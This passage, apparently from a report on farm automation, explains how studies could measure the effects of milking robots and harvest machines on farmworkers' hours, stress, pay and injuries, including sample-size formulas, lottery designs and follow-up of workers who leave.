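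Even the research on milking robots often falls short. Of the 15 studies of working time in Martin and colleagues' review, at most about half compared working time before and after the robot was installed, and at most about half allowed for the months when people and cows were still adjusting.

### How many people a study needs

A carefully designed study can still miss an effect if it includes too few people. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size if it exists. To compare the average scores of two equal groups, they need roughly:

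people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the groups, d, is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. To detect a difference of 0.3, researchers need 15.68 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group. On a stress scale with a standard deviation of seven points, that is a difference of about two points.

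Tambadou's Canadian study of 115 dairy farmers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations, or nearly four points on the same scale. It found a difference of 1.3 points. A study would need about 455 farmers in each group to detect a difference that small.

Studies of hired workers need larger samples, because people on the same farm share a boss, a machine and the weather, and so tend to give similar answers. The within-farm correlation, r, measures how similar. It is zero if workers on the same farm are no more alike than workers on different farms, and one if they all give the same answer. With m workers from each farm, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

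1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten workers per farm and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The required sample rises from 175 to 333 people per group, so each group needs 34 farms. If researchers interviewed 50 workers per farm, 21 farms per group would be enough, but they would have to do 1,050 interviews per group instead of 340. Adding farms is usually cheaper than interviewing more people on each one.

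A study of this size is realistic. Two groups of 34 farms would require 680 interviews, about a quarter of the 2,598 in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Findings from the National Agricultural Workers Survey (NAWS) 2021–2022* (2024).

Injuries are much harder to study because they are less common. If five in every 100 workers get hurt each year, detecting a fall to four would take about 6,700 workers per group, even before allowing for similarities among workers on the same farm. Researchers would therefore have to use existing records covering many farms and several years.

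### Studies that could settle the disputes

The best way to measure a machine's effect on hours and stress is to compare farms that all want it. Suppose 68 growers apply for a subsidised harvest platform, but the supplier can deliver only 34 this year. A lottery decides who gets one now and who waits until next season. Researchers survey the crews on all the farms before the first delivery and again during the harvest. Because the order is random, the farms still waiting show what would have happened without the platform.

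For such a study to be useful, researchers would have to record the whole working day, including repairs, alarms and desk work, and keep family members' hours separate from employees'. They should also measure picking speed to tell whether the crew used the time the platform saved to rest or to pick more. The comparison ends when the other farms get their platforms, which is too soon to detect a gradual loss of skill or gradual shoulder damage.

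Payroll and injury records are better for studying effects that appear slowly. Researchers can use invoices to find out when a farm bought a machine, payroll to compare what the same people earned before and after, and insurance claims to see who got hurt. Farms that bought the machine a few years later can serve as the comparison group.

Researchers could also use a greenhouse's tracking data to see whether pickers worked faster, or made more injury claims, after it began ranking them. But workers who are afraid to report injuries won't appear in the claims, and contractors' crews won't be on the farm's payroll. For claims involving tractors, researchers would also need a record of whether anyone was driving.

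Researchers can learn how much pressure workers feel only by asking them. Clinics, legal-aid groups and migrant organisations can reach workers who would avoid a researcher sent by their employer. But the people these groups already know may have more complaints than average, so statisticians should choose participants at random, for example from a list of all worker housing in a county. The interviews should take place away from the farm and in the worker's own language.

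An audit would test the growers' claim that digital records make wages more accurate. Observers could count a random sample of boxes on farms that use scanners and farms that use paper, then compare their counts with the number credited to the pickers. A few weeks of counting would give the error rate for each method, which neither side now has.

Workers who leave are the hardest to follow, so researchers need each worker's phone number, and perhaps a relative's, before the machine arrives. They could then call every three months for two years and pay people for their time. They could use the format of the cancelled American survey, a calendar of where each worker was in every week of the past year, including periods without work. Researchers would also need to follow workers from farms without the machine, since many seasonal workers change farms anyway. They would also have to call guest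 workers whom the grower didn't invite back.

Each of the four views makes predictions that these studies could contradict.

| View | Study | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Lottery for delivery dates | Hired workers are as tired and sore as before, because a faster pace has cancelled the benefit |
| Upgrading | Payroll records and follow-up of people who leave | Workers employed before the machine arrived, including those who left, earn no more than similar workers elsewhere |
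| Control and division | Worker surveys and payroll records | Tracked workers have as much say over their pace as untracked ones, and the pay gap between technicians and other workers doesn't widen |
| Rearrangement | Lottery for delivery dates, with work diaries | The working week shrinks by as much as the machine saves on its own task, and no other task gets harder |

A finding of "no significant difference" would count as evidence only if the study was large enough to rule out an effect that matters. Growers and unions could agree in advance on the smallest effect that matters, for example two points on the stress scale or 50 cents an hour. That would make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result as too small to matter.
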